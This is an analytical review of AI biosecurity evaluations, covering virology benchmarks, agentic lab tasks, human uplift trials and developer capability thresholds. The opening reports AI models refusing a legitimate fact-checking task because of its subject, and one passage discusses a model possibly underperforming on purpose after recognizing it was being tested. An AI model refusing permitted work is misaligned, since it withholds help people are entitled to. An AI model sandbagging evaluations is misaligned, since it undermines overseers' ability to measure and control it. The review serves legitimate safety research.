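A model can fail a refusal benchmark by helping with something dangerous or by refusing legitimate work. Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, encountered the second problem when he asked a group of AI agents to fact-check his review of biosecurity benchmarks. Nearly every model refused because of the subject, so he checked the facts by hand. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the over-cautious models mostly refused questions close to the dangerous ones, not plainly harmless ones. The debate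 about danger mainly concerns the other two families of benchmarks, which measure ability.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The main example of a knowledge benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. Its questions cover problems that come up in virology laboratories and use images as well as text. They are multi-select, so several of the listed statements may be true and a test-taker has to pick exactly the right ones. With five statements there are 32 possible answers, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time.

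This format helps explain why people do so badly. Virologists answering questions within their own areas of expertise averaged 22.1%, according to Chan and colleagues, while the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%. (The experts' average is 21.6% in SecureBio's current chart.) An older model, GPT-4o, roughly matched the median virologist, according to *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025). GPT-6.2 Astra now scores about 61%, nearly three times the experts' average and about three points more than the model before it, GPT-6 Astra.

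A model that scores 61% on the VCT still gets about two in five questions wrong, so evaluators can still use the test to tell which of two models is better. Comparing models with experts no longer helps with this, because the best models all score far higher than the experts.

High scores on multiple-choice tests sometimes come from shortcuts, such as noticing that the longest option is usually correct. SecureBio's updated version, VCT-v2, makes shortcuts harder, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on that too. Unless VCT-v2 is easier in some other way, shortcuts probably don't account for much of the model's score.

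The VCT also covers only one part of biology. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, set new highs on three of the four knowledge benchmarks in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, did modestly better than GPT-6 Astra on a test about human pathogens but worse on one about molecular biology and another about highly specialized knowledge. Someone who saw only the VCT results would have concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra had improved at biology overall.

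An average can also hide where a model has improved. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research institute RAND, looked at individual tasks using item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate how difficult each question is. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, *b*:

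P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Suppose a benchmark has 90 easy questions (*b* = −3) and 10 hard ones (*b* = 2.5). If a new model raises ability from 2 to 3, its expected score on the easy questions stays above 99%, while its expected score on the hard ones rises from 38% to 62%. The model has become much better at the only questions still useful for measuring improvement, but the average rises only from 93% to 96%, so the test appears to be near its ceiling and the model appears to have barely improved.

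Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models, but a harder group still does, and recent gains are concentrated there. Researchers theorize that these harder tasks are also the ones that matter for real-world risk. That is a reason to worry more than average scores alone would justify, but the link between those tasks and actual harm is unproven.

### Scores corrected for refusals

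SecureBio's 61% is a refusal-corrected score, which leaves out responses where the model declined to answer. A model that refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 of the other 60 right would have a corrected score of 60%, but it would score 36% if refusals counted as wrong answers.

The corrected score roughly indicates how much help a person could get by defeating the safeguards. As SecureBio itself points out, it does not show how much help an ordinary user would get with the safeguards on.

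The correction can also distort the measurement of ability. A model that refuses the most dangerous questions is scored only on the rest, so its corrected score is too high if those questions are easier. Scores are also harder to compare between models that refuse different questions, because each model is scored on a different set. The problem looks small for GPT-6.2 Astra on the VCT, where four versions with different safeguards all scored between about 59% and 62%, but it can be much larger on other tests.

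### What agents can do with software tools

The benchmark *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether models can do a job, not just whether they know how. It gave eight models three tasks that combine biology with programming: designing DNA fragments, getting past the screening that DNA companies apply to orders, and writing instructions for a laboratory robot. Each model attempted each task ten times, and software marked the results, giving partial credit.

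For comparison, the researchers paid biologists to do the same jobs without AI. Each had a doctorate or similar industry experience, at least a year of hands-on molecular biology, and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per job and spent 175 hours in total.

| Job | Experts' average | Models' scores | Models with a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA fragment design | 33% | 70–100% | 8, of which 3 refused more than half the time |
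| DNA order screening | 22% | 39–78% | 4 |
| Robot instructions | 20% | 51–100% | 8 |

The headline result that every model beat the median expert on all three jobs is a little too strong for the screening job, where three models refused every time and a fourth refused more than 90% of the time. Of the four that produced a usable score, the weakest was at the 54th percentile of the experts. Refusals can also affect a corrected score. In the table, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% for fragment design, but only on the minority of attempts that it didn't refuse.

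The experts' scores are surprisingly low, and Liu and colleagues give good reasons to think that the test underestimated their ability. Biologists normally design DNA by hand or with dedicated software, but this test required them to write a program, and some lost marks for programming errors. They were paid for "reasonable effort" and got no feedback between jobs. A biologist who scored 33% could be competent at the same work in an ordinary laboratory. The result shows that the models are good at biology when it is set as a programming problem, which is a narrower claim than that they are better than biologists.

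Liu and colleagues also tested one task in a real laboratory. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote instructions for a robot to carry out a routine step with a standard commercial kit. A person loaded the instructions and passed any error messages back to the model, which corrected its mistakes. All three attempts worked. The model did better than it had in simulation, probably because it hadn't always checked its work there, whereas now a person gave it the error messages. A test run entirely on a computer can therefore understate what a model would do with a little human help.

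The three jobs correspond to steps on a possible path to harm, and Liu and colleagues hope that such tasks could eventually be combined into an estimate for the whole path. The tasks don't yet cover every step. Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which have to succeed, and a benchmark tests three of them. If a person using the model succeeds at each tested step 90% of the time and at each of the other seven half the time, the whole project succeeds in about 0.6% of attempts. Perfecting the three tested steps would raise this only to 0.8%. If the tested steps stayed at 90% but the model raised the other seven to 80% each, the project would succeed about 15% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, and people can try again, but a benchmark that covers three steps out of ten may still miss most of what determines the outcome.

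SecureBio has since made harder agentic tests. In one, a model has to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers that describe them. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% on the tasks, in some cases doing better than the published results. On a harder screening test, the same version scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

### OpenAI's newer tests

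OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its biological tests by purpose. One group helps determine whether a model has reached the company's High level, at which it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A second group is for Critical, the next level up, and a third is only informational. OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High.

The company still uses written tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model aimed at life sciences research, lists one on virology troubleshooting and three others, along with newer tests such as predicting how a protein functions. Several evaluations of GPT-6.2 Astra go further and ask whether a model can do research that nobody has published. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picks out four that he had not seen before:

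- **Bio-Probe** asks a model to estimate how likely it is that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have read the answers.
- **EUREKA-Bench** asks a model to invent new methods for making predictions in computational biology. It scores how accurate each method is and, separately, how novel.
- **A simulated laboratory**, from an outside group called Sequitur Research, gives a model several weeks' worth of work on harmless organisms. The model has to plan the experiments, run the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no human guidance once it starts.
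- **Expert red-teaming of new ideas** had two leading pandemic scientists use a version without safeguards. They gave it short, open-ended prompts, as someone without specialist knowledge might.

OpenAI reasonably calls the first three exploratory. If Bio-Probe marked each result only as right or wrong, one lucky guess would move the score by almost five percentage points. The simulated laboratory assumes an advanced, well-equipped facility that few people planning harm would have, and OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for a worrying result.

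The two pandemic scientists judged GPT-6.2 Astra weak at devising new threats because it struggled to combine known ideas creatively. This is consistent with ABC-Bench results, where models did worst on the one task that had no published method to follow. But it is the opinion of two people who deliberately prompted the model as novices would, so it is weak evidence of what a skilled and persistent user could get from it.

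It is also unclear whether the model tried its best on OpenAI's tests. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that results fell slightly on the High-level tests but rose slightly on the Critical-level tests. OpenAI also reports that the model showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz therefore worries that it may have underperformed on purpose, and doubts that it belongs at Critical but isn't sure. SecureBio's separate benchmarks also gave mixed results, so an error in one company's tests is a less likely explanation. These results can't rule out deliberate underperformance, because a model that held back on one set of tests could also hold back on the other.

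### Does a high score mean danger?

Critics of biological benchmarks object that a model's score on a written or computer-based test may not predict what a person could do with its help in a laboratory. Turner's review is largely about this gap between test scores and laboratory work. Chan and colleagues write that the VCT, though difficult, does not establish that anyone could carry out an experiment from start to finish.

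One objection to biological benchmarks is that their questions come with the relevant facts already picked out, whereas someone in a laboratory first has to notice that something is wrong and describe it accurately. A novice may also not know which of the model's suggestions to trust. And somebody still has to do the work by hand, which AI has so far helped with less.

Cai, who works on these tests at SecureBio and co-wrote ABC-Bench, takes the opposite view. According to a summary of Cai's talk, the team tried AI-written protocols in real laboratories and confirmed that the capabilities carry over. If this refers to the robot experiments in ABC-Bench, as seems likely, the evidence is sound but narrow, because it consists of three runs of one routine step and the robot supplied manual skill that a novice would lack. Chan and colleagues also mention an analysis that disputes how much of a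 barrier tacit knowledge is, on the grounds that researchers have overstated it. If that analysis is right, written tests predict more than the critics think.

Even people who accept the objection can reply that high scores still matter. A model that knows hardly any virology can't give much expert help with it, so a low score used to be a good reason for reassurance. Once a model outscores the experts, that reason is gone, even though the high score proves little about how much help the model can give. OpenAI followed this logic in 2025 when it treated GPT-5-Thinking as having High biological capability.

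The reply is right, but it supports less than it may seem to, because the test is useful whether a model scores above or below the experts' average. Suppose officials think a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that a dangerous model would beat the experts' average 98% of the time, and a harmless one 20% of the time. A score below the average would then lower the chance of danger to about 0.3%, and a score above it would raise the chance to about 35%.

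If models improve until harmless ones also beat the experts 98% of the time, a score above the experts leaves the chance of danger at its original 10%. Officials no longer have the reassurance of a low score, but the high score isn't evidence that the model is dangerous.

The VCT's comparison with experts seems to be in roughly this position. Precaution is reasonable when nobody can rule danger out, particularly if the precautions impose little burden. But the same argument will apply to every frontier model from now on, so officials can't use it to decide which models deserve stricter treatment. If they relied on it alone, they would treat all new models alike, regardless of the test results.

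A low score is not complete reassurance either, even with good elicitation. A model might do poorly on virology questions and still be very good at running specialized biological software.

### Evidence that would connect scores to risk

The most direct evidence would come from comparing models' benchmark scores with how well novices do laboratory work with each model's help. Researchers could give several groups of novices the same harmless task, each with a different model. If the groups with a model that scored 60% on the VCT succeeded much more often than those with one that scored 30%, the VCT would be a useful warning sign. If all the groups did equally well, officials would have little reason to care about the difference in scores. A trial of one model can't show whether higher scores predict more success, however many people take part, because it includes only one score.

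SecureBio builds automated benchmarks, but its *When AI outgrows our best scientists* argues that testing a model alone can mislead, because scientific work increasingly comes from a person and an AI system working together and responding to each other. It concludes that controlled studies of uplift will be essential. The argument also implies that results could differ a good deal between users, and Chan and colleagues want evaluators to report uplift separately for each level of expertise. They suggest that someone with some university biology may gain more than a complete novice, because that person can ask better questions and judge the answers.

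Better comparison groups would help too. Liu and colleagues recommend letting experts use their normal tools, even if the AI agents use different ones. Their benchmark would then compare models with biologists working as they normally do, rather than with biologists taking a programming test.

Chan and colleagues also want evaluators to measure five things separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, doing the physical work and recovering from failure. Published benchmarks cover the first three fairly well. Among the benchmarks described here, only three robot runs and a simulation cover the physical work. The simulation also covers recovery from failure, but only for a model working alone in an imaginary, well-equipped laboratory. None of the benchmarks measures whether a model's advice could help a person with ordinary equipment get a failed experiment to work.

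## What trials with people have found

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with the model or with only ordinary resources, usually a search engine. The two groups should then have similar skill and patience on average, so if one does better, the cause is either the model or luck.

### A worked example

Suppose 40 volunteers each get a kit for building a small radio. Twenty may search the web, and the other twenty may also ask a model. By the end of the day, the first group has built 5 working radios and the second has built 8.

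Success rose from 25% without the model to 40% with it, a ratio of 1.6. Researchers often report an odds ratio instead, which compares successes with failures in each group. Here the odds were 8 successes to 12 failures with the model and 5 to 15 without it, so the odds ratio is 2. A journalist could truthfully write that the model added 15 percentage points, raised success by 60% or doubled the odds. Ratios also don't show the starting rate, since a rise from 1% to 2% is a doubling too.

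With so few people, luck could account for the whole difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −14 to +44 percentage points for the difference in success rates, and from about 0.6 to 4 for their ratio. The results are therefore consistent with the model lowering the success rate or quadrupling it. If 400 people took part and succeeded at the same rates, the interval for the difference would narrow to 6 to 24 points, and luck would no longer be a good explanation.

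When researchers report "no significant difference", they mean that luck could explain the gap, not that the model made no difference. If the model in the radio example really raised success from 25% to 40%, a trial with 40 people would detect this less than one time in five.

### The first trials

The classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 had no comparison group, so it could not measure uplift. In 2024, RAND published a study with a comparison group. It assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack on paper, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. Experts rated how viable the plans were, and the difference between the two groups' ratings was not significant (p = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). If the model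 had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large about 64% of the time.

OpenAI's study of the same year had 100 participants. Chan and colleagues reported that GPT-4 gave participants at most a mild gain in accuracy over using the internet alone, and that this gain was also not statistically significant. Both studies are now out of date. RAND's covered models from the summer of 2023, and its 15 teams were too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

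Anthropic's own trials in 2025, by contrast, showed notable uplift with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and helped persuade the company to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Zhang, Knight and colleagues also criticize earlier trials for being extremely small, with perhaps 8 to 10 participants.

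### Novices in a real laboratory

None of these studies involved laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial that did. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that stand in for steps of more dangerous work, without being taught the techniques. All of them could use the internet, but the comparison group had AI tools blocked, while the other group had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters.

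The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of 77 people succeeded with AI (5.2%) and five of 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a range from 0.24 to 2.62. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate.

The other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was on a task that 69% completed with AI and 55% without it, and the AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Across all tasks, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the fourth, so an early lead tends to show up again at later steps.

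Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the chance of some benefit is about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the one they registered beforehand. The upper limit of 2.62 is probably the most useful number in the paper, because it suggests that these models did not triple a novice's chances on an average task.

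The trial was too small for its main question, but the researchers had little reason to expect this. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the specialists and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. The work proved much harder, and at the success rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The volunteers also had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, so the trial can't show whether a novice could have obtained them, with or without a model.

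### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave novices only digital work, from eight sets of biology questions and programming tasks, and found a much larger effect. In their main result, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with the internet alone, with a range from 2.63 to 6.87.

The 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, since its range is labelled as one. Success rates rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. That is still a large gain, and even the bottom of the odds ratio's range is well above 1.

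On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. On the fourth, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices with AI scored 25.3%.

These comparisons with experts rest on fewer people than the study's total of 57 suggests. Only ten people, none with a scientific background, answered the written questions. They alternated between working with and without AI, in an order that was not random. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, did the longer computer tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without AI. Ten people answering many questions can show convincingly that AI helped those ten, but they are a small sample of novices.

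AI helped novices in every test but one, in which the researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that explained the method they needed. Novices scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The result is shaky because some of the models refused to help and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. But it fits the idea that much of a model's value to a novice comes from finding the right source, and that a good enough source can replace the model.

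Nearly 90% of the participants with access to AI mentioned no difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Some may have had difficulty without mentioning it, but if the safeguards had stopped many people, more would presumably have said so.

### Specialists and written plans

Anthropic's recent trials have used people with more training. In April 2026, it reported two trials with Claude Mythos Preview. The participants in both were biologists who had doctorates or similar training but no background in weapons or defence. In the first trial, participants had 16 hours to write a full protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

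The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The Mythos group did significantly better than a comparison group that had only the internet, but that group had just six people. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

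In an earlier round, users of a still older model, Claude Opus 4.5, did better than users of Opus 4.6, averaging 5.6 critical failures. The ten Opus 4.5 users had four days to fit in their 16 hours, while the later groups had three. The extra day may have helped, or the gap may be due to chance. A difference of one critical failure between groups of ten is not good evidence that one model is more dangerous than another.

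The second trial asked ten biologists to plan a catastrophic scenario with the model's help. Graders did not consider any plan both greatly improved by the model and likely to work. All ten had access to the model, so graders had to estimate the uplift instead of measuring it. The 16-hour exercise with the newer Mythos 5.2 had the same weakness.

The largest trial of written plans came in July 2026 from Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. They tested an unnamed model before its release, with 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. The 139 people in the biology part had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. Some planned without the model, some used it from the start, and others planned without it and then used it to revise their plan. Experts graded the plans without knowing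 who had used the model.

Gupta and colleagues found "material uplift" only in the radiological part, and the weakest signs of uplift in biology. After they added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded their criteria. Those criteria were strict, requiring a gain to be statistically significant and to cover at least a tenth of the scale, both for people who started with the model and for people who revised with it. A finding of "no material uplift" therefore does not mean the model gave no help, because they would have reported the same finding if it had raised a plan's estimated chance of success by nine points, or had helped only the people who started with it.

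In the same trial, experts rated the model's instruction in 19% of the biology cases as equal to that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. However, the biology plans of people who used the model were not materially better than those of people who only had a search engine.

### Why the results diverge

| Trial | Participants | Work | Time allowed | Result in biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks | 156 hours over eight weeks | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |
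| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Questions and computer tasks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Accuracy up from about 5% to over 17% |
| Anthropic, first trial | 28 biologists | A written protocol | 16 hours | 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 139 people with some coursework | Written plans | One or two planning sessions | No material uplift |

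Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing estimates from paper, computer and laboratory studies. RAND's *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* (2026) notes that the meaning of an evaluation result depends on design choices that researchers often leave unstated. This also applies to these trials, where four of those choices matter most.

Volunteers in Hong's and Zhang's trials used much the same models, from mid-2025, so newer models can't explain why one trial found so much more uplift than the other. The difference is probably due to the kind of work, since one trial set written tasks and the other laboratory tasks. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because they needed to see how a practised person moves and what healthy samples look like. The models also often gave wrong answers on one of the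 core tasks, and novices would have had trouble noticing the errors.

The Amazon trial was also on paper, so the difference between paper and bench work does not fully explain the results. The comparison group may explain why the Amazon result differed. People with a search engine can already write a fairly plausible plan, which leaves a model less room to improve it. On the Virology Capabilities Test, people with a search engine scored 5.1%, barely better than guessing, so almost any real help would have produced a large relative gain.

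The drop from 6.6 critical failures to 4.3 in Anthropic's trials suggests that newer models help more, though the groups were small. The Amazon trial is hard to interpret because outsiders don't know how its unnamed model compares with the best ones.

**Skill with AI.** Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using the same models. On a test of molecular biology, for example, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while the assisted novices scored 25.3%. Anthropic found something similar with its biologists. When Mythos Preview wrote the protocol by itself, it averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists averaged with its help. People were evidently not using the models to their full capability.

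Training participants to use AI might improve their results. Most specialists interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such evaluations, thought that participants in safety trials should have AI training or already know the tools. Some also warned that people can rely on a model too much. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. On the one task with enough successes to analyse, neither previous experience with AI nor heavier use of it clearly made a difference. This is only weak evidence against the idea that practice would have changed the result, because the trial was too small to detect anything but a strong pattern.

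If a model mainly saves time, a short trial may exaggerate its value, because the comparison group runs out of time before it can catch up. But a longer trial can widen the gap between the groups. On most of Zhang's tests, people with AI kept improving as the hours passed, while people without it hardly improved.

The participants also represent different kinds of attackers. Undergraduates stand in for an amateur working alone, and trained biologists for a more serious group. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang (2026) proposes that evaluators state in advance which kind of attacker they have in mind, including the attacker's knowledge, budget and available time. This would make it easier to tell whether two trials have conflicting results or measure different risks.

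### What makes these trials difficult

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift trials in biology and other fields. Many of the problems they describe are familiar from medicine, but some are worse with AI and one is largely new.

Unlike a drug, an AI model can change during a trial, because a company may update the model or its filters without telling the researchers. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse requests it used to accept. Hong's volunteers got GPT-5 in the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end, so the trial's result is an average over a changing set of models. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee researchers a fixed version. This would solve the problem if companies agreed to it, and a company testing its own model can do it itself.

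Cheating is also easier than in a drug trial, since anyone in the comparison group can open a chatbot at home. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the study's devices, but four of the 76 people in the comparison group admitted to using it occasionally. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. Researchers cannot hide from participants whether they have a model, and someone who expects AI to help may try harder or may trust a bad answer.

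Choosing the comparison group may be the hardest decision, because fewer and fewer people work without AI. Comparing a new model with the internet alone is clean but increasingly artificial. A government deciding about the model might care more about what it adds to the models people already have. But if researchers only make that second comparison, they can miss a large change that happens slowly. If 10% of novices succeed without AI and each new model adds four percentage points, 30% will succeed after five models. No single trial would have shown more than a four-point gain, and a small trial would miss even that. Anthropic avoids this problem by measuring uplift against the tools available in 2023.

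A trial can test only a few of the ways someone might cause harm, and it must use harmless tasks in place of harmful ones. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which proposes a framework for measuring harmful uplift, therefore recommends that researchers check how closely each harmless task resembles the one it replaces. Otherwise, they might find no uplift only because they chose the wrong task.

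Some researchers doubt that trials should try to give a yes or no answer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for describing how AI changes the way people work instead of seeking statistical power, partly because regulators do not currently need a single go or no-go answer. Such descriptions are useful. The detail about YouTube, for example, is probably more informative about the laboratory trial than its main p-value. But if a government made release depend on biological tests, it would need a yes or no, and a detailed description of a dozen volunteers would leave that decision to whoever read it.

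### Trials and the release calendar

Every new trial needs new volunteers, because the previous ones have already learned the task. Hong and colleagues ran eight weeks of laboratory sessions, ending on 22 August 2025, and published the results about six months later, on 18 February 2026. Designing the trial and recruiting people took additional time.

New models come out faster than researchers can finish these trials. Anthropic published its system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 only three weeks apart. If researchers had started an eight-week trial of Mythos 5.1 on the day its card came out, Opus 5.5 would have been out for about five weeks when they finished, and they would still have had to analyse the data.

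A developer can start trials earlier, on an unfinished version of the model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview because trials take longer than automated tests, and it used automated scores to argue that the early version was about as capable as the final one. Relying on those scores is reasonable when the two versions are weeks apart. Over a longer gap, it depends on benchmark scores tracking what people can do with a model, which the trials have called into question. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests building statistical models that predict uplift for new systems from earlier trials, but such predictions would need results from many more trials than researchers have published.

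If a trial finds that a model helps novices a great deal, a more capable successor will probably help them at least as much, unless its developer adds better safeguards. A finding of little or no uplift is much weaker evidence about the next model. Zhang's result is therefore a fairly good guide to the least that today's models could do for a novice at a computer, but Hong's does not show that today's models would still make so little difference in a laboratory. The newest model in Hong's trial came out in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

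## How biological thresholds are set and judged

After testing a model, a developer must decide whether it is dangerous enough to need stronger protections. It does this by comparing the results with a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which it promises further measures. If careful people can disagree about whether the same results meet the threshold, a law that made release depend on it would be hard to apply fairly. Critics of such a law suspect that all biological thresholds have this problem.

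### What a threshold has to specify

Whoever writes a threshold must choose which users to consider. One model might guide a biology undergraduate through work that normally needs a trained technician, but teach a professor nothing new. Another might save the professor a year of research, but give advice too technical for the undergraduate to follow. The first model would meet a threshold for novices, and the second would meet one for experts.

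Companies usually pair novices with known weapons, because a novice would most likely have to copy an existing one. They pair experts with novel weapons, which few people could create. A novel weapon is also harder to defend against, since health agencies may have no treatment for it and DNA companies may have nothing to compare an order with.

Whoever sets a threshold also has to choose a point of comparison. If it is fixed, such as the AI models of 2023, small gains can add up until they cross the threshold. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies and found that some instead compare their models with competitors' models. They warn that this could weaken standards across the industry, because each company's riskier model would make the next company's look normal.

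A threshold can be an amount of computing power, a test score or a description in words. Lawmakers like computing power because a developer knows the figure in advance and can't easily dispute it. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) suggested covering developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It added that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two thirds every year, matching a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take a tenth of that in a little over two years, and the threshold would miss the new model.

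A test score is closer to what officials care about, but a threshold based on one goes out of date. A threshold set at the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test would no longer distinguish between frontier models, and nobody knows whether a higher one, such as 70%, would mark a real increase in danger.

Thresholds described in words last longer and can refer directly to the danger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use them, but they then have to interpret them.

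### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons.

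Footnotes define CB-2 much more precisely. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least comparable to COVID-19. The people using the model are a realistic but strong team, with millions of dollars and support from recent graduates of top doctoral programmes. Without the model, and with no AI better than the best of 2023, they would have to recruit a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps only hundreds.

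The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two levels. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one "critical capability level" for this kind of misuse.

| Company and level | Who gets help | Threat | Compared with | The company's cyber counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Known | Not stated in the threshold | Real help with known methods of attack |
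| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-funded team without a leading specialist | Novel | The best AI of 2023 | Whole operations run by the model alone, with new methods |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with some relevant training | Known | Tools available in 2021 | Removing bottlenecks that keep attacks from growing in scale |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model can do the whole job through laboratory equipment | Mainly novel | Not stated | Attacks on many well-defended systems without human help |
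| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | People with low to medium resources | Either | Expected harm in set scenarios | Enough help with major attacks to add severe expected harm |

The lower levels are much alike. The upper levels of Anthropic and OpenAI also look alike, but a model could meet one and not the other. Suppose a leading specialist wants to create something new and a model makes the work feasible for the first time. The model would meet OpenAI's description of Critical, which covers help to an expert, but it might not meet Anthropic's CB-2, because it helped the specialist without replacing one.

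Biological thresholds mostly describe what people can do with a model's help, so applying them also requires a judgement about what those people would have managed without it. Cyber thresholds mostly describe what a model can do by itself, which a tester can check by watching the model. Biological thresholds would therefore be harder to apply even if biological tests were as realistic as cyber tests.

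Anthropic keeps its cyber tiers outside the Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers only dangers the company considers potentially catastrophic. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds this odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks the company needs to deal with them in practice. The federal order has a threshold for cyber but none for biology, whereas Anthropic's policy has two for biology.

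*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### The new wording of CB-2

Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". It calls the change a clarification and covered it again in its August Risk Report. The earlier wording concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

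The new version of the threshold looks narrower than the old one. If a model halves the time a team's leading specialist needs, it has clearly helped an expert-backed team, but it has not substituted for anyone. Mowshowitz also considers the new version narrower for this reason. He thinks replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one.

The new wording does have the advantage of being more definite. Any decent research assistant is some help to an expert-backed team, so a threshold based on help also needs a rule for how much is too much. The new threshold is whether a team could do without a specialist, which testers can at least partly assess by comparing teams with and without one.

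Only two weeks after the change, though, Anthropic applied the new wording to Claude Mythos 5 and found the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models. The company may have clarified the threshold because it expected a close case, but outsiders can't tell whether Mythos 5 would also have fallen short of the old wording.

### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2. This is one of the better-documented threshold decisions.

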